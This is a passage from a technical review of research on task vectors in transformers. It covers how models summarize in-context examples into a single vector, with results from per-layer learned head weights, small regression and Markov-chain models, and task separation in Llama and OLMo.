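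The result matches what Li and colleagues found at the commas in multi-part answers. Neither experiment rules out that the arrow's state contains a plan for all three attributes that the model doesn't read from there. In the car experiment, the vector at the arrow could influence later tokens only through attention. A classifier trained to predict from the arrow's state which attributes the answer will contain could detect such a plan, if there is one.

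### Combining many heads across all layers

The car experiment spreads the task over several tokens. A task might also be spread over many layers and attention heads at the same token. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that earlier methods inject a vector at one hand-picked layer and that function vectors give every selected head the same weight. They build a separate vector for each layer instead:

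$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell,j}\, \bar a_{\ell,j}$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell,j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ over prompts that demonstrate the task, and $\omega_{\ell,j}$ is a weight learned by gradient descent. If a layer has two heads with average outputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned weights are 0.5 and 3, the vector for that layer is (1, 3). An unweighted sum would be (2, 1). The model adds each layer's vector to that layer's hidden state, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

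GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, so each task requires learning 448 weights. Saglam and colleagues learned them on prompts with shuffled labels. The demonstrations in these prompts no longer reveal the task, so any improvement has to come from the vectors. They compared the result with several other methods on 15 tasks. The table shows accuracy on some of these tasks for prompts without demonstrations.

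| Task | Task vector | Function vector | Learned weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 69.9% | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Product to company | 28.7% | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| Antonyms | 29.6% | 35.2% | 53.5% |
| English to French | 25.4% | 23.4% | 53.5% |
| Person to occupation | 8.1% | 4.3% | 36.3% |
| Synonyms | 2.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Finding a location in a text | 27.2% | 37.9% | 27.3% |

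The learned combination had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered each task without demonstrations and with five shuffled ones. The exception was in the task of finding a location. In-context vectors, the best of the other methods on many tasks, also use a different vector for each layer, and Saglam and colleagues attribute the method's success to this.

The learned weights differ from an ordinary task vector in the number of heads, the number of layers and the amount of training, so the comparison can't show whether the single location was the problem. Each task had a training set of 10,000 samples, and training ran for 120,000 steps of 256 prompts, or about 31 million prompts in total, whereas an ordinary task vector comes from one prompt. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, a vector trained at a single token and a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than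 the demonstrations did, so training can produce large gains without spreading the vector out. Learning the weights for just one layer of GPT-J would separate the effect of training from the effect of spreading the vector out.

Saglam and colleagues ran an experiment on numerical functions to answer a similar objection, that their method is just a form of fine-tuning. They used small GPT-2 models trained to infer a function from pairs of numbers. These models fail on prompts longer than those in their training data, because they never learned to use the later positions. Adding vectors with 96 learned weights restored accuracy to about its normal level. A standard fine-tuning method that changed about 196,000 weights did not notably improve accuracy.

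The vectors worked by restoring the final hidden states the model has when it works normally. For linear functions, the divergence from those states on overlong prompts fell from 1.10 to 0.30, compared with 0.65 for a function vector. Hendel and colleagues' method doesn't apply here because these prompts have no separator token to take a vector from.

This experiment doesn't test the limit that Dong and colleagues propose. A linear function that turns several numbers into one is a rank-one map, so even a single merged demonstration could in principle represent it. The demonstrations also remain in the overlong prompts, and the vectors may partly help the model to read them. The only two-way mappings among the 15 language tasks are antonyms and synonyms, where the same instruction works for either word. It is still unknown whether vectors at every layer could get the model to write "a" and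 "A" in the right cases. The learned weights don't help answer this, because Saglam and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in which heads received large ones.

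## Do transformers always form such a summary?

Nobody knows exactly which tasks appeared in a pretrained language model's training data. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch choose the tasks, so they can check whether it summarizes its examples and then change the training to see when it no longer does. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, did this mainly with linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden weights $w$, and each example pairs a list of six numbers $x$ with the output $y = w^\top x$. The model has to predict the output for a new $x$.

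### A test with a known task

The prompts have no separator. They start with a placeholder token $z$, followed by inputs and outputs in turn:

$$[z,\ x_1,\ y_1,\ \dots,\ x_k,\ y_k,\ x]$$

Yang and colleagues use Hendel and colleagues' patching test, but take the hidden state from the last output, $y_k$, and use it to replace the hidden state of $z$ in the short prompt $[z, x_{\text{test}}]$. They count a task vector as formed if the patched model clearly beats the same model without a vector and comes close to the model's performance when given examples.

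A three-layer model roughly met this standard. Its mean squared error with the vector was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without information about the task. It did slightly better with examples in the prompt. But each task's vector came from 50 prompts. With a vector from one prompt, patching was no better than guessing, whereas Hendel and colleagues needed only one prompt. Regression weights can take any value, so two tasks can be almost identical, and a vector from one prompt is apparently too noisy to distinguish them.

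In the second layer, each output attended mostly to itself and the output before it, and each input attended to the output just before it. These attention weights suggest that the model builds the vector by passing a running estimate of the task from one output to the next, and that it uses the latest estimate at each new input.

### When the model can do without a summary

Putting an arrow between input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, was enough to stop the vector from forming in Yang and colleagues' models. They found none with three other extraction methods either. They suspect that a pretrained model has learned from text what an arrow means, while in their models it only provides an extra step of computation. Dong and colleagues' linear theory suggests another reason, which is that a model benefits from collecting examples at the arrows only if training randomly deletes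 tokens.

Model size also mattered. In tests with inputs of four to nine numbers and models of three to eight layers, the vectors were clearest with up to seven numbers and up to five layers. In deeper models, no single layer held the task, and patching was often no better than guessing. Widening the hidden state from 64 to 256 numbers also weakened the vectors for regression. A larger model can probably work out each answer directly from all the examples, so it relies less on a stored estimate of $w$.

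Widening had the opposite effect on whole-number tasks where the model had to map $x$ to $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$. There were only nine of these tasks, because $a$ and $b$ could each take three values. The researchers think these tasks offer no easy shortcut, so the extra width gives the model more room to store which of the nine it was given.

A more direct test of whether access to the examples matters limited each token's attention to a window of 3, 5 or 7 tokens. In a five-layer regression model, the vector then stayed usable throughout long prompts, whereas with full attention its usefulness faded after the first few examples. A model that can't look back at early examples has to carry forward what it learned from them. This suggests that transformers summarize examples more when they can't look back at them, though the restriction didn't produce a stable vector in every setting. It also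 made ordinary predictions slightly worse.

### Training a vector into place

In an eight-layer model with ordinary training, patching was close to guessing on all the synthetic tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss:

$$\underbrace{\ell\big(M(P_i),\ f(x_{i+1})\big)}_{\text{answer from the examples}} \;+\; \underbrace{\ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\ \tau_i),\ f(x_{\text{test}})\big)}_{\text{answer from the vector}}$$

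Here $M$ is the model, $f$ is the task, and $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and the next query. The vector $\tau_i$ is the hidden state at the $i$-th output, in a layer chosen before training. The second term penalizes the model if it can't answer a new query from $\tau_i$ alone, so training pushes the model to encode the task at that position and layer.

When the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the model, the vector worked almost as well as the examples, and performance with examples in the prompt stayed about the same. An eight-layer model can therefore fit the task into one vector with little loss in performance, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so.

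The second term also made some models more robust. With it, models trained on $\sin(w^\top x)$ did better on $\sqrt{w^\top x}$, a function not used in their training, and models trained on the whole-number task adapted better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. For linear regression, the gains were small, and models trained with the second term did worse than ordinary ones when the inputs and weights were scaled up.

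Another test used sequences from 100 small automata, machines that restrict which token can follow which. The second term improved predictions slightly with clean examples, and more when 4 of the 32 examples had random labels or came from a different automaton. However, the second term also gives the model an extra query to learn from for each vector, which could explain some of the improvement. Training a comparison model on the same extra queries without patching would separate the two effects.

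Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, built a bottleneck into the transformer so that it had to infer the task explicitly. The bottleneck extracted the right information about the task, but the later part of the model had trouble applying it to new cases, so predictions on unfamiliar data were generally no better than those of a standard transformer.

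### A circuit that pools evidence

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced how a model builds and uses a task vector. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, each with ten states. To predict the next state, the model needs to know the current state and which chain produced the sequence.

They replaced the information on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. In models trained on few chains, four steps remained. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each token. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state:

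$$\theta = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat p = f(s_n;\, \theta)$$

The average $\theta$ is the task vector, and $\hat p$ contains the predicted probabilities of the next state. This is the summary account, $f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$, with the first three steps as $\mathcal{A}$ and the second MLP as $f$.

The first MLP is essential because attention alone would lose the order of the states. For example, the sequences ABABAB… and AABBAABB… both contain A half the time. If $\lambda$ adds 1 when the current state is A and another 1 when the previous state is A, its average is 1 for both sequences, so the model can't distinguish them. If $\lambda$ is instead 1 only for the pair AA, the averages are 0 and 0.25. This kind of rule needs the nonlinear step that the MLP provides.

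### Swapping the vector between sequences

To confirm the last step, Gibson and colleagues gave the model a task vector and a current state that came from different sequences. They ran the model on a sequence from chain A and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from chain B and replaced that layer's output with the saved output.

Suppose state 3 usually leads to state 7 in chain A and to state 2 in chain B. If the sequence from B has reached state 3, the model should predict 7 if it takes the chain from the vector and only the current state from the sequence, and 2 if it takes both from the sequence.

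In a model trained on 128 chains, the predictions closely matched those of an ideal predictor that inferred the chain from the first sequence and took the current state from the second. This test is more precise than copying a whole hidden state because it replaces only what the second attention layer adds. The second sequence's current state stays in place, so the patch can't carry over the current state from the first.

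The researchers also trained linear decoders to find out what the vector contains. It encoded the probability of each training chain rather than the frequencies of the transitions in the sequence, as long as there weren't too many chains for the vector's size. These probabilities are the posterior weights that Yan and colleagues found in their small models.

### What changes with more training tasks

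When trained on more chains, the same network learned a different method. It used an induction head to predict the next state from what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, instead of summarizing the sequence to recognize its chain. This method works for chains the model has never seen, but it needs a longer sequence to predict equally well.

| Number of training chains | What the model learns |
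|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognize the chain with a task vector |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head first, then a task vector after enough training |
| Above about 7,000 | An induction head that it is expected to keep |

The lower threshold depends on which method develops first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but learning to recognize the chains takes longer as their number grows. Near 94 chains, training runs that differed only in their random start either formed an induction head early or never formed one. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up recognition by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain directly, the threshold rose tenfold.

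The upper threshold is an extrapolation. With $K$ chains, the time before the model switches from the induction head back to the task vector grows roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, so it would be about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the model memorizes, puts the threshold at about 5,000. The researchers attribute the threshold to capacity, mainly the size of the vector and the second MLP's ability to turn it into predictions. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one layer from that MLP lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first MLP made almost no difference.

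Wider models only delayed the switch to general statistics, so Yan and colleagues attribute it to a lack of data on each task. This explanation and the capacity limit may apply to different ranges. With more chains, there is less data for each, so memorization is slower, which fits the lower threshold. The capacity limit concerns only the upper threshold.

A task vector can also handle new chains. The simplified circuit can't form an induction head, but it learned to predict unseen chains well when it trained on enough chains and its vector had about 100 numbers or more, one for each possible transition. When it trained on only a few chains, it memorized them, even with a vector that large.

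### Tasks the model keeps apart

A model also needs separate representations of two tasks only if it treats them differently. Han, Song and colleagues studied this in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, using a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs. In each problem, only four inputs affected the output, all from one of four separate groups. A model that recognizes the group needs about four examples to find the weights, while one that doesn't may need up to 16.

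The error fell in steps during training. First, the hidden states for one group separated from the rest at layer 5, and the error on that group dropped sharply. The other three groups separated later, and their errors dropped then. At the intermediate stage, when those three were still mixed together, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-5 states with the average for another group. Swaps among the three had little effect, but swaps between them and the first group raised the error sharply. At the end of training, every swap between groups raised it. When they used groups that shared some inputs, the overlapping groups never fully separated.

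They also trained a model on several families of functions, including ordinary linear regression, sparse linear regression and a slightly bent linear function. The model learned these three well, but its hidden states hardly distinguished them and it used the same attention heads for all three, so one method may be enough for them all. The shared attention heads are better evidence for this than the hidden states, which are uncertain evidence because the paper's appendix describes the same plots as showing clear separation and lists different families.

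For pretrained models, the researchers measured separation by checking whether most of each hidden state's ten nearest neighbors came from the same task as it did. They fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of tasks: finding a word of a given type in a sentence, and applying a logical operation to binary numbers. They also gave the original model a more informative prompt.

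| Version of the model | Word types: separation | Word types: accuracy | Binary: separation | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers worked best, as expected if they identify the task. But training the last ten layers still raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 points, even though it couldn't have changed the separation, which the researchers measured in earlier layers. The prompt produced the highest separation on both sets, yet accuracy on word types rose by only nine points. It helps if the model can tell the tasks apart, but its later layers also have to be able to perform them.

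### From small models to language models

The pooling step has a counterpart in pretrained models. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), a function vector is a weighted sum of one vector per example, and it doesn't depend on the query. The weights favour examples that make the task clear, whereas attention in the Markov-chain circuit spreads broadly over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues think larger models also pool evidence in early layers and decode it later, but they note nobody has yet found the full circuit for a task vector in a large language model.

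The vector's location carries over less well, since the regression models stored the task at the outputs and formed no vector at an arrow, where pretrained models do form one. Vectors also vanished from regression models with eight layers, yet patching works in LLaMA 30B, which has 60. One reason may be that a regression model has to calculate a new function from the examples instead of selecting stored knowledge, and a deeper model may be able to do that without storing the result in one place. Saglam and colleagues also report that existing task-vector methods often fail on regression.

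The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 come from one small network and chains with ten states. Text contains overlapping tasks that nobody can count, some common and others rare, so a language model may well summarize some of them and look others up. Language models also develop less abruptly. Han and colleagues found that separation and accuracy rose gradually and together across saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B.

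Averaging also discards the order of the evidence. This does little harm when a fixed rule or chain generates every example, but averaging fails for nested brackets, and the small model that Yan and colleagues trained on them stored the whole history instead. Natural text has both kinds of structure. Yang and colleagues propose adding their second loss term when training larger models, which would also test how much of what those models learn from a prompt can fit into one vector.
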